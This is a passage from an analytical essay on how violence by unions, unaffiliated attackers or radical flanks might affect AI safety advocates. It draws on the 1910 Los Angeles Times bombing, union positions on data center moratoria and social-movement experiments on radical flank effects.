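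The alliance has a better case on federal preemption, the attempt to stop states from regulating AI. The letter to Congress noted that AI companies, investors and lobbyists had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this in 2025 and had failed several times. Unions and safety groups both opposed preemption, but so did many Republicans. Congress had also declined to act before the declaration or the letter existed, so at most the coalition formed around a position that was already winning.

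Unions have more visibly affected data center bills, usually against the advocates' interest. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reports that building trades unions worked against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor later vetoed, and against proposed standards in Illinois. In Pennsylvania, state senator Katie Muth said she had trouble getting fellow Democrats to support her bill to regulate data centers because unions backed a competing bill that she considered weaker.

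### Data centers divide the unions

Construction unions have a lot to lose from a slowdown. Data centers account for at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in central Ohio, one of its officials told Levy, and for at least half at an electricians' local in the Washington area. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania recruited no apprentices for four years as nearby power plants closed, but it has since assembled a class of more than 200 because data centers need so much electricity. Technology companies have also paid for some of the training, including $10 million from Google for a union-backed electricians' program.

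Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, responded to the charge that labor was allying itself with the richest companies in the world. If his union refused the work, he said, "the data centers would still be getting built." He is probably right about a single union, since perhaps only a third of data center construction is unionized. All the trades acting together could delay construction much more, which is one reason the companies value them as allies. Union members often speak in favor of projects at town meetings where almost everyone else is opposed.

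Nurses, flight attendants and teachers don't get work from building data centers, and they mostly encounter AI as something an employer buys. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) shows how differently their leaders responded when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers. Jamie Brown, co-president of the nurses' union, accused hospital executives of using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing and override nurses' judgment. But of the half-dozen or so union leaders who stood with Sanders in April, only two explicitly supported a slowdown.

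| Organization | Size | Position on a data center moratorium, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North America's Building Trades Unions | More than 3 million workers | Champions data centers; has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | About 900,000 members | Against; told members in May to lobby Congress |
| National Nurses United | Not given by Bloomberg Law | For; formally backs Sanders's legislation |
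| Association of Flight Attendants | Not given by Bloomberg Law | Wants to slow down, but has not endorsed the legislation |
| American Federation of Teachers | Nearly 2 million members | Does not support it; defers to the AFL-CIO, though its affiliate for professors endorsed it |
| AFL-CIO | Nearly 15 million workers | Against; wants union labor and conditions on energy, water and taxes |

Journalists often describe this as a split between blue-collar and white-collar workers, as in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement*. That is roughly right, but the teachers show that a white-collar union can dislike what AI does at work and still decline to fight the building trades over it. Todd Vachon, a labor scholar at Rutgers University, thinks this dispute is harder to settle than labor's earlier arguments over climate policy, "because the actual technology is the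 threat." Workers could disagree about a pipeline without either side building machines to do the other's jobs.

Meanwhile, the share of Americans who oppose a local data center rose from 49% in March to 61% in July in a University of Pennsylvania poll that Jacobin cites. New York's governor imposed the country's first statewide moratorium that month. In the autumn, building trades unions and businesses formed a coalition to promote what they called "common-sense" regulation of data centers, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*. They seem to have concluded that opposing limits was no longer enough.

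Safety advocates therefore have no single labor movement to ally with. If they campaign for a moratorium, they will please the nurses and offend the electricians. If they stay out of the argument, they can keep both as potential partners on liability or testing, but they give up a policy that would directly slow the training of larger models. The declaration takes neither side, since none of its principles mentions data centers.

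### The June convention

AFL-CIO delegates tried to settle the matter in Minneapolis from June 7 to 10. In the part of Resolution 7 on data centers, they demanded that companies build and run them in the United States with union labor, pay their fair share of energy and water costs, and lose any tax breaks if they broke the conditions attached. The delegates promised to defend households from higher bills but did not ask for fewer data centers. When Mueller asked Shuler shortly afterwards whether she would support a moratorium, she said no.

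Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, told Bloomberg Law that the resolution fell short. She wanted all the unions to meet and discuss how AI was affecting each industry, and she wanted a plan to build the technology differently from the start, so that labor was not just reacting to it. The resolution still passed easily. Its compromise lets every union carry on as before, which keeps the federation together but gives safety advocates little to join.

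One passage was more promising for safety advocates. The delegates pledged to campaign for their AI agenda with "elected officials, civil society, philanthropy and businesses" and resolved to stop billionaires from "recklessly unleashing untested and potentially dangerous technologies". A safety group could easily support a demand for testing, but the delegates were probably thinking of software that manages workers, not a model that might escape human control.

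### Talk of oligarchs, strikes and violence

Union leaders have spoken with hostility about the people behind AI. Axios reported that they and Senator Sanders attacked "AI oligarchs" at the April event. Sanders named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison and said they wanted "to replace human workers". Shawn Fain, president of the autoworkers' union, said "a handful of billionaires want all the profits". In June, Shuler told Axios that politicians were either with workers or "with millionaires".

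None of this is support for violence. Sanders wanted a law, Fain has been pressing for a 32-hour week, and Shuler wanted candidates to take a side. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters, whose union represents many drivers, asked the government to require a human safety driver in robotaxis. Anyone who followed their advice would bargain or vote. Naming individual billionaires does give angry people someone to blame, and an unstable listener might take it as a reason for violence, as he might a warning about extinction. If that is enough to make safety advocates responsible for an attack, then Sanders and many union leaders are responsible too.

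Strikes are not militancy in the sense used here either, even when they are disruptive and expensive. Mueller mentioned tens of thousands of Samsung workers who had threatened to strike over AI, and Shuler did not rule out more walkouts in the United States. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, argued in March that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). The rules on digital replicas that his members won after their 2023 strike support his claim. They also suggest that strong unions could reduce the risk of sabotage, because members who have won something by striking have a reason to think lawful pressure works, while white-collar workers without a union have no such experience.

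The closest thing to a complaint of intimidation by union members involved workers who supported a data center. In Joliet, Illinois, a resident told the city council that union members with signs reading "vote yes for union jobs" had "bullied a lot of people" on their way into a meeting, Levy reported. This was one person's account of rude behavior. But a safety group that opposed such a project could face hostile union members even as the leaders of other unions signed its declarations.

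Unions seem to have said little publicly about the 2026 attacks. The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on Altman's home the same day, but no similar statement from the AFL-CIO or a large union has attracted attention, and there may not be one. Their silence doesn't imply approval. Safety groups had to respond because the suspect had posted on their forums, while nobody has connected him or the unknown Indianapolis shooter with a union. If police arrested a union member for burning an AI company's office, reporters would call the AFL-CIO within hours, and probably also the organizations that signed the letter to Congress with it.

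## The 1910 Los Angeles Times bombing and the allies of the accused

In April 1911, detectives arrested a senior official of an American union over a series of bombings. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), a forerunner of the AFL-CIO, declared him and his brother innocent and promised a large sum for their defense. Seven months later, both men pleaded guilty. AI safety advocates have few precedents for how union violence affects a union's allies, and this case is among the best documented.

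### The open-shop fight in Los Angeles

An open shop may hire non-union workers, while a closed shop may hire only union members. San Francisco's unions had won closed shops in many trades by 1910, while employers in Los Angeles had kept unions weak. Harrison Gray Otis, who owned the *Los Angeles Times*, helped form an employers' association whose members made up 85% of the city's businesses. Hannon's *McNamara Bombing Case (1911)* describes how the association could ruin a firm that hired union workers by organizing a boycott or getting banks to cut off the firm's credit.

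San Francisco's employers told their unions that wages would have to fall unless Los Angeles became a union town too. The San Francisco unions therefore backed a strike by Los Angeles metalworkers, which began on June 1, 1910. Six weeks later the Los Angeles city council unanimously banned picketing, and police arrested strikers who defied the ban.

The AFL had been hostile to Otis for years. In 1907 its executive committee secretly voted for "a war fund for use in attacking the Los Angeles Times", according to HistoryNet. The committee probably meant boycotts and organizing, but after the 1910 bombing the phrase would have been very useful to any prosecutor.

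### The bombing

The ironworkers' union had about 10,000 members, who put up the steel frames of bridges and tall buildings. About one in a hundred of them died on the job every year, and they earned about $2.50 a day. In 1905, during a long fight with the steel-erection companies, union officials began paying men to dynamite non-union building sites. Hannon counts 70 such explosions between 1908 and 1911, which killed nobody and did about $1,000 of damage each. Some small firms gave in, and ironworkers went from among the worst-paid building workers to among the best-paid, so the officials had some reason to think sabotage worked.

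The theory that people turn to violence when they lose lawful options explains only part of this. The picketing ban removed one such option in Los Angeles, but the ironworkers had already been bombing sites for five years. Early in the 1905 strike, the largest company had offered them most of what they wanted, and they responded by demanding more.

John McNamara, the union's secretary-treasurer, directed the campaign from Indianapolis and sent his younger brother James to Los Angeles. Just after 1 a.m. on October 1, 1910, James's bomb exploded beside the *Times* building while the night staff were at work. The fire that followed killed 20 people, or 21 by some counts. James had also left bombs at the homes of Otis and an official of the employers' association, but they hurt nobody.

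Otis quickly blamed "anarchic scum" in the labor movement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two brothers and 16 sticks of dynamite* (2024). He had no evidence yet, but one union turned out to be responsible, and he used its crime against unions in general.

### Why the AFL believed the brothers

The city's mayor hired a private detective, William Burns, whose men caught James McNamara in Detroit along with another bomber, Ortie McManigal. McManigal confessed and said John had given the orders. To get John out of Indiana before a union lawyer could go to court, Burns sent California officials a telegram falsely saying John was already under arrest. Union leaders called John's removal a kidnapping.

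In 1907 a jury had acquitted another union leader, "Big Bill" Haywood, of murdering a former governor of Idaho. That case had also involved a bomb, an accomplice's confession, private detectives and a hurried trip across state lines, so it was reasonable for the AFL to suspect a frame-up. But detectives had found about 200 pounds of dynamite in a vault in the ironworkers' headquarters building, and the brothers' supporters had to believe that somebody had planted it.

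Samuel Gompers, the AFL's president, asked Clarence Darrow, who had defended Haywood, to take the case. Darrow was reluctant because, according to Hannon, he was privately certain the brothers were guilty. Darrow later denied having known this from the start. Gompers told him he would go down in history as a traitor to labor if he refused. Darrow then asked for a guaranteed defense fund of $200,000, about $4.5 million in 2009 dollars, and the AFL agreed. *McNamara Brothers Trial* puts the fund at $250,000. Ordinary wage earners contributed much of the money.

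Gompers publicly insisted that the brothers were innocent. He visited them in jail in September and passed on their assurances to union members. Labor's supporters argued that leaking gas had caused the explosion, and an AFL commission agreed. About 50,000 people saw a film about John, *A Martyr to His Cause*, at a Cincinnati theater. Many prominent liberals outside the unions also defended the brothers (O'Donnell 2000).

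The campaign worked for several months. Otis's son-in-law, who helped run the *Times*, worried that many people in Los Angeles now believed the brothers had been framed.

### Job Harriman's campaign for mayor

Job Harriman, a labor lawyer and leading socialist, represented the McNamaras before Darrow did. He stayed on the defense team while he ran for mayor against George Alexander, whose administration had introduced the picketing ban and hired Burns.

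Harriman's party was formally allied with the unions. *No Make-Believe Class Struggle* (Johnson, 2000) describes how the Socialists and a union political club chose their candidates together in August 1911. Four of the nine candidates for city council were union officials. On Labor Day, more than 20,000 people marched through the city and stopped to cheer outside the brothers' jail. Gompers had long disliked socialism, but he came to Los Angeles that month and told a crowd to make "Harriman and Labor" its slogan.

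The campaign used the case as proof that employers controlled the police and the courts. A Socialist newspaper printed portraits of the brothers behind bars, surrounded by pictures of jailed strikers. Besides providing the brothers with legal defense, Harriman was asking people to vote for him partly on the claim that the city had persecuted innocent men.

### The guilty pleas and the election

By November the defense was in serious trouble. McManigal would not take back his confession, and a federal investigation had given the prosecutors access to the union's files. On November 28, police arrested the defense's jury investigator for bribing a prospective juror. Prosecutors later tried Darrow twice over the bribery and failed to convict him.

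Darrow had already been negotiating in secret. The prosecutors set a deadline of December 1, four days before the city election, because they wanted the pleas to hurt the Socialists. Nobody warned Harriman. On that day James pleaded guilty to the *Times* bombing and John to the bombing of a Los Angeles ironworks. The judge sentenced them on election day, James to life in prison and John to 15 years.

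| Candidate | First round, October 31 | Runoff, December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| George Alexander | 16,790 (37%) | 85,739 (62%) |
| Job Harriman | 20,183 (44%) | 51,796 (38%) |
| William Mushet | 8,191 (18%) | Eliminated |

Hannon blames the pleas for Harriman's defeat and says the race had been too close to call. Emery (1934), in *J. B. McNamara, the Oldest Political Prisoner in the World*, says his victory had been assured. The first-round results make both claims doubtful. Mushet was a fiscal conservative who, according to Johnson, drew most of his support from the *Times* and from disgruntled businessmen. If nearly all his voters had moved to Alexander, Harriman would have lost by about 55% to 45% even without the guilty pleas.

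The electorate had also changed. California's men had approved women's suffrage on October 10 by only 3,587 votes, according to the California Secretary of State. Three times as many people voted in the runoff as in the first round. Homestead Museum's *The Last Hope of Socialism is Gone* (2020) treats the bombing as pivotal to the campaign but also points to this much larger electorate. De Leon (1911), in *The Los Angeles Mayoralty*, denied two days after the vote that women's suffrage explained the result, but he led a rival socialist party and had his own reasons to want Harriman's party blamed.

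Johnson adds that Harriman's opponents had succeeded in portraying his party as radical, partly helped by the party's own radicals, and that almost all its votes came from the working class. Only about 15,000 people in the city belonged to unions, so he also needed many non-union voters.

The pleas probably lost Harriman votes, since his share fell by nearly seven percentage points between the rounds. But his total rose by more than 31,000 votes, which suggests his support did not collapse. There were no opinion polls to separate the effect of the pleas from that of the new voters.

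### What the AFL and the ironworkers paid

The AFL mainly lost trust. Gompers said that the brothers had deceived him and that the AFL had always denounced violence. That was probably true, but he had told working people to give money to two guilty men. John Wigmore, the dean of Northwestern's law school, attacked Darrow for spending "laboring men's innocent money" on clients he knew had committed murder. Gompers kept his job until he died in 1924. The Los Angeles unions fared worse, and Hannon reports an estimate that the guilty pleas set them back twenty years.

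Gompers also lost support on the left for abandoning the brothers. Emery, writing in the radical magazine *Labor Defender*, accused him and other labor leaders of howling "for blood" after the pleas, and called James a fine fighter whom they had betrayed. Emery is a partisan source, but his article shows that some radicals were still angry more than twenty years later. Socialist Party members had the same argument among themselves. In May 1912 the party banned its members from advocating violence, and later removed Haywood from its national executive committee for opposing the ban.

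Federal prosecutors in Indianapolis charged dozens of ironworkers' union officials with conspiring to carry explosives on passenger trains. The jury decided the cases of 40 defendants and convicted all but one or two. The union's president was sentenced to seven years. The trial cost the union at least $150,000. Counting legal bills and the bombers' pay, each explosion cost the union about $2,000, twice what it cost the companies. By 1915 the companies' association was stronger than ever.

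But the union survived. It had about 12,000 members in 1912–13, slightly more than when the bombing began, and it paid its imprisoned leaders $25 a week. The members evidently forgave John McNamara more readily than the public did. After he left prison in 1921, he spent several years as business agent of an Indianapolis local, according to The Samuel Gompers Papers Project's *James McNamara, Gompers, and John McNamara, 1911*.

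### The Commission on Industrial Relations

The bombing arguably also did labor some good, because it made people ask why workers had become so desperate. On December 30, 1911, the social reformer Jane Addams, future Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis and others petitioned President Taft for a federal commission on the conflict between labor and industry. Congress created the US Commission on Industrial Relations the following year. It held 154 days of hearings and questioned hundreds of people, including Otis, Darrow and Haywood. Its final report called for "the rapid extension of the principles of democracy to industry."

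The commission was a gain for labor, but it is weak evidence that violence works. Two members dissented because they thought the report put too much of the blame on employers, and Congress cut off the commission's funding. Admirers say its work influenced the labor laws of the 1930s. Even if they are right, the ironworkers waited decades to benefit, because the steel-erection companies' open-shop campaign lost its force only after the Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Act in 1937. An inquiry might also have happened without the bombing. A coal strike in Colorado in 1913 and 1914 killed 74 people in seven months, which would have given reformers enough reason to ask for one.

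The petitioners also risked much less than Gompers had. They wanted to know what had caused the conflict, and the answer didn't depend on whether the McNamaras were innocent.

### Why vouching was so expensive

An ally who vouches for an accused person risks being wrong about something the accused already knows. The McNamaras had strong reasons to lie to Gompers, and he had little means of checking what they told him. Every rally and donation then made being wrong more damaging. Gompers and Harriman also had no control over when the truth came out. The lawyers on both sides settled the timing, and the prosecutors chose the week that was worst for Harriman.

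Unlike the ironworkers, whose losses came mostly from their union's own crimes, Gompers and Harriman lost because they had linked their names to crimes committed by others.

They could have protested against the way Burns took John out of Indiana without saying anything about his guilt. Burns had sent a false telegram, and the guilty pleas didn't change that. But it is much harder to raise $200,000 from wage earners for the principle of lawful extradition than for an innocent man. Vouching for a defendant can also work, as it had in Haywood's case four years earlier, and it brought Harriman crowds and famous speakers until December 1.

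### How far the comparison fits safety advocates

No AI safety group is known to have vouched for anyone accused of an attack. After the firebombing of Altman's home, safety groups condemned the violence and denied any real connection with the suspect. They also have no alliance like Harriman's. Some have signed a declaration or a letter to Congress alongside a union, but without vouching for the innocence of its members.

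Safety advocates are also outsiders to the labor movement, so a safety nonprofit could condemn an attack and leave the suspect's defense to the union. Gompers could hardly stay silent when police had arrested an official of one of his own unions and Otis was accusing all of labor of murder. Union officials also backed the McNamaras' bombing campaign with union money and kept explosives at headquarters. If a member of a modern union attacked a data center alone, the union's leaders and their allies would bear far less responsibility.

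The liberals who defended the brothers from outside the unions are a closer match for AI safety advocates. It's unclear how much this defense hurt them. Four weeks after the guilty pleas, at least some prominent reformers still had enough influence to ask a Republican president for a commission and get one. This is weak evidence that outside allies recover faster than unions do.

The comparison would fit much better if safety groups and unions ran joint campaigns and shared candidates, as the Socialists and unions did in Los Angeles. If police then arrested a popular union organizer for sabotage, on evidence mostly from an AI company's own security staff, union members might well suspect a frame-up, and they would expect their allies to say so. A safety group that asked only for a fair trial would not be discredited if the organizer later confessed. Until then, some of its partners would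 probably call it a traitor, as Gompers threatened to call Darrow.

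## Radical environmentalists and the experiments on radical flanks

Gompers and Harriman lost trust because they had publicly defended men who turned out to be bombers. But a moderate group that has never defended such people can also gain or lose support when someone on its side commits arson. Much of the research on this concerns environmentalists, who, like AI safety advocates, warn of a catastrophe and blame particular companies for it.

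### The Earth Liberation Front and "ecoterrorism"

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) began in England in the early 1990s and soon spread to North America. It had no leaders or membership list. Small cells set fires or wrecked machinery, then claimed responsibility in the group's name. In October 1998 one cell burned buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, causing about $12 million of damage. The resort was expanding into forest that environmentalists wanted to preserve as lynx habitat. The ELF's American arsons killed nobody, partly by luck, since an arsonist can't be sure a building is empty.

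The word "ecoterrorism" is older than the ELF. Writers usually credit it to Ron Arnold, a campaigner against environmental regulation, who used it in a magazine article in 1983. By 2005 the FBI had adopted the insult as an official category, and a senior FBI official told the Senate that year that eco-terrorists and animal rights extremists were the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. Agents began arresting the people behind Vail and other fires that December. In 2007 a federal judge in Oregon sentenced ten of them to between three and thirteen years in prison, treating some of the arsons as terrorism.

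Some peaceful activists suffered for it. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had investigated people connected with Greenpeace and other advocacy groups, sometimes on weak grounds, and had classified some investigations of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism cases. But the large environmental groups kept at least some of their influence. In April 2007, weeks before the Oregon sentences, the Sierra Club and Greenpeace were on the winning side when the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government could regulate greenhouse gases. This is weak evidence about public support, though, because judges are supposed to ignore a group's popularity.

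Elections are a better test. Farrer and Klein (2019), in *How Radical Environmental Sabotage Impacts US Elections*, argue that voters see saboteurs and nonviolent organizations such as the Green Party as similar, and think less of all of them after an attack. According to *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024), Farrer and Klein found that the Greens received fewer votes where sabotage had occurred nearby. This looks like blame by association, since the Green Party did not commit the sabotage. But most Americans know little about the Greens, and an organization with an established reputation might lose less support. Lost votes are also only indirect evidence of whether an organization would lose members or donations.

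The causation may partly run the other way. In a post for LSE (2019), Farrer and Klein report that since the 1980s radical environmentalists have been more likely to turn to arson and sabotage in places where Green candidates had stood and lost. That fits the theory that aggrieved people resort to violence when lawful remedies fail. Ruby Montoya, who confessed in 2017 to damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline, gave much the same reason when she blamed a "broken federal government". But Green candidates in the United States nearly always lose, so the pattern may only mean that places with enough environmentalists to field a candidate also have more radicals.

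Few activists go as far as Montoya. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) asked whether repeated failure might push climate activists toward sabotage or violence, and judged that the movement's radical flank is much smaller than headlines suggest.

### Contrast and contamination

Psychologists call it a contrast effect when radicals make moderates look more reasonable by comparison. Radicals can also make moderates look worse, if people's dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone who shares their cause.

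The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect in 1984. According to Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, he argued that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights organizations in the 1960s because more radical ones had appeared. If AI safety donors behaved the same way, the most moderate nonprofits might raise more money after an attack. But it's hard to establish cause and effect from historical cases, since radicals sometimes adopt extreme tactics because the moderates are already winning.

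*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that avoided that problem. In one, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that its members held marches and teach-ins. Others read that they blocked traffic, doused streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of another, peaceful group. Support for the peaceful group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about the radical tactics, and 5.01 among the rest.

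The other experiment had 1,656 participants and used descriptions of climate groups. In one version, the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderates averaged 73 out of 100 with that version, compared with 69 when both groups were peaceful. Willingness to sign the moderates' petition or attend their events rose by a similar amount. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike.

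The radicals' aims made almost no difference to the moderates' standing. A group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year improved their standing only if it also used radical tactics. If that holds for AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on smarter-than-human systems will not by itself make a request for safety testing look more moderate.

These gains are small, and the experimental conditions favored them. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, and nobody told them that the groups were really one. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent who convinced the public of this could shrink the benefit or turn it into a loss. Garry Tan tried roughly that in April when he called Daniel Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI member".

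### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the research in a journal in 2024.

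Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. That increase is weak evidence on its own, because a United Nations climate summit was in the news during the same two weeks. Stronger evidence is that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Following the news more closely might explain both changes, but then greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should probably have gone with more support for climate policies too. That link was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

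So Friends of the Earth seems to have gained supporters without advancing the policies it wants. If an AI safety group's donations and sign-ups rose after an attack on an AI company, its staff could easily and wrongly conclude that the attack had helped their cause, even if legislators were no more willing to regulate AI.

Just Stop Oil's members inconvenienced many drivers but attacked nobody. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* notes that commentators repeatedly accused the group of harming its own cause. Joly, a researcher at the Free University of Berlin, found in a survey experiment that people disliked obstructive climate protests, but that the protests had no significant effect on support for the activists' goals. Just Stop Oil gave up disruption in March 2025 and claimed victory, because Britain had agreed to its demand for no new North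 Sea oil and gas licenses.

### Riots in Barcelona and in American cities

Violence had worse results in Barcelona. *"If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd"* (Muñoz and Anduiza, 2019) uses a survey of 1,500 residents that was under way in May 2016 when police evicted squatters from a former bank. The local chapter of 15M, a popular and almost entirely peaceful movement against austerity, had held meetings there. For several nights, rioters built burning barricades, damaged property and fought the police, and dozens of people were hurt.

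Support for 15M among respondents with an opinion fell from 65% before the riots to 55% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the people interviewed before and after, the researchers estimated a loss of 12 percentage points. They used past votes to judge how people had felt about the movement beforehand. Support fell by about 7 points among core supporters, but by more than 15 among weak supporters and among people who had not voted for any party. Support had not recovered when the interviews ended about two weeks later.

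Muñoz and Anduiza could not separate the effects of the riots from those of the eviction, the police response or politicians' statements about the riots. This makes the study weaker evidence about violence in isolation, but that matters less to a safety group, which would also have to deal with the arrests and the politicians.

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied protests led by black Americans between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. In 1968, violent protests probably shifted white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, enough to decide the election for Richard Nixon. Places with riots may have differed from other places in many ways, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect. Rain keeps people off the streets but is otherwise unlikely to change how they vote months later.

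He thinks news coverage explains much of the difference. Reporters wrote about civil rights when police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers, and about crime and disorder when protesters started the violence. The public's concerns changed too. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. By August 1967, about 41% named crime and public order instead.

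### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Simpson and colleagues asked about a named peaceful group, whereas the Barcelona survey measured opinions of a movement that included some of the rioters. People may have turned against the rioters without thinking any worse of the rest of the movement. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint alienated people from the activists who used them. The researchers found no evidence that these tactics damaged the wider climate movement.

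Disruption is also different from violence. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals can help or harm moderates, but concluded that violence makes harm more likely. Moderates can benefit even from unpopular radicals, but only if the public understands the radicals' concerns and doesn't think they have crossed a moral line. Where that line falls may vary by country. Hendrik Meyer, a Hamburg researcher, suspects that blocking cars in Germany offends people much as violence does elsewhere.

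But violence can't be the whole explanation, because moderates have sometimes gained from it. In a British experiment by Dasch and colleagues, 485 people read an invented news story about a campaign for greener food at a university. In one version, a group injured a security guard and harassed people who ignored its petition. This version increased readers' support for the peaceful group campaigning beside it. In an American experiment about fracking, with 455 people, the main effect was that the violent group lost support.

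Participants in these experiments could see who had done what, but Muñoz and Anduiza doubt that ordinary citizens know a movement well enough to tell its factions apart. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, tested what moderates can do about this. A moderate climate group gained from the presence of radicals when it actively distanced itself from their actions, but not when it endorsed them.

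Even clear separation may not be enough. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 French citizens, far more than in the other experiments. It compared a peaceful march with the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists and climate policies, and the less willing they were to join the movement. The extreme protests also did not increase support for a more moderate group. A moderate group might therefore get the small benefit seen in the American experiments, but it should not count on it.

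The effect of a radical flank also depends on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. After a month of heavier coverage of Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads, news articles were more favorable to the milder Fridays for Future. Reader comments were also more favorable in left-leaning outlets, but less favorable in right-leaning ones. The same pattern did not appear over longer periods. AI safety advocates have sought support from both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, so a reaction that divides left from right could hurt them more than it would hurt a purely left-wing movement.

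| Study | What the radicals did | Effect on moderates or the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Damaged property, threw stones or advocated violence | Small gain for a moderate group |
| Dasch and colleagues | Harassed and injured people (British experiment) | Gain for a moderate group |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Occupied, blockaded or damaged property | No gain for a moderate group; less support for climate policy |
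| Social Change Lab | Blocked a motorway | Small gain for Friends of the Earth; none for climate policy |
| Muñoz and Anduiza | Rioted for several nights | Loss of about 12 points for the whole movement |
| Wasow | Took part in violent protests | Shift of white voters away from the Democrats |

### Violence by strangers with a job grievance

If the laid-off clerk who damages a data center has no link to any safety group, the experiments by Simpson and colleagues come closest to her case, because their moderates had nothing to do with the violence. But their moderates and radicals belonged to the same movement, whereas the clerk wants her job back and safety advocates want to prevent extinction. The experiments don't show whether radicals also affect neighboring movements.

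In the Barcelona survey, the riots affected support for the movement most closely related to 15M but did not lower support for unrelated movements. If the public thinks of lost jobs and extinction as separate issues, the clerk's sabotage would probably neither harm nor help safety advocates much. If people see a single anti-AI movement, advocates might look better by contrast or share the blame, and the studies disagree too much to say which is more likely.

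Any benefit to AI safety advocates would probably be too small to notice. Even under favorable conditions, moderates gained only about four points out of 100, and the participants had just read a description of them. Friends of the Earth was already well known in Britain, but many Americans have probably never heard of PauseAI, and a group won't seem reasonable by comparison to people who don't know about it. The experiments are also a poor guide to the effects of murdering an executive, because their invented radicals threw stones, damaged property and hurt a guard, but killed no one.

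### Violence by members of an allied union

Some white voters seem to have punished the Democratic Party, which had championed civil rights, for riots in the 1960s that it did not organize. Wasow's findings and the votes the Greens lost after other people's sabotage are therefore some of the best evidence on what an ally might lose.

Applying his numbers to AI would be a mistake. Ryan Enos, a political scientist quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, warned that racial politics have changed since the 1960s and that the destruction then was far greater than in recent unrest. The Democrats also held the presidency in 1968, so voters could blame them for failing to keep order. A safety nonprofit that signed a letter with a union isn't responsible for keeping order, and the burning of one data center would be a much smaller event than a season of riots.

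The Barcelona results may be more useful broken down by sympathy than averaged. Support fell least among people already committed to the movement and most among the half-interested, whom a safety–labor coalition is supposed to win over. If a union member set fire to an AI company's office, a PauseAI volunteer would probably stay in the coalition, but a state legislator who had joined because she was concerned about children using chatbots might leave.

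The Austrian experiment suggests that the safety group should condemn the attack. Condemning it is harder for a real ally of the union than for the experiment's invented climate group, because the union's members may think the police have arrested the wrong person, as the McNamaras' supporters did in 1911. The experiment compared distancing with endorsement, so it does not show whether the public would accept a statement that condemned the arson but took no position on who was guilty.

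### Violence by a safety group's own supporters

If a group's own supporters commit the violence, the public may see that group as the radical flank, and it would then no longer benefit from contrast with a more radical group. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the size of the peaceful group's gain. Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff found a similar reaction in six experiments on causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a cause after learning of extreme protests for it.

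These experiments apply to a group that plans or approves an attack, which no AI safety group is known to have done. They apply poorly to Moreno-Gama's case, because he had some connection to PauseAI but was not quite a member. The researchers also told participants which group was responsible, whereas in April people were arguing about that.

Other safety organizations might escape much of the damage. A think tank that asks for safety testing could even look more reasonable beside a disgraced protest group. But if the French results apply, the same attack would make the public less willing to support the rules the think tank wants.

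### The claim that one attack would stigmatize the whole field

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, makes the much stronger prediction that a single violent act would probably "permanently brand the entire movement as extremist". According to the essay, critics could then dismiss every safety argument without answering it, politicians would cancel meetings, and payment companies and web hosts would drop safety groups. It also warns that opponents could stage an attack and blame advocates for it.

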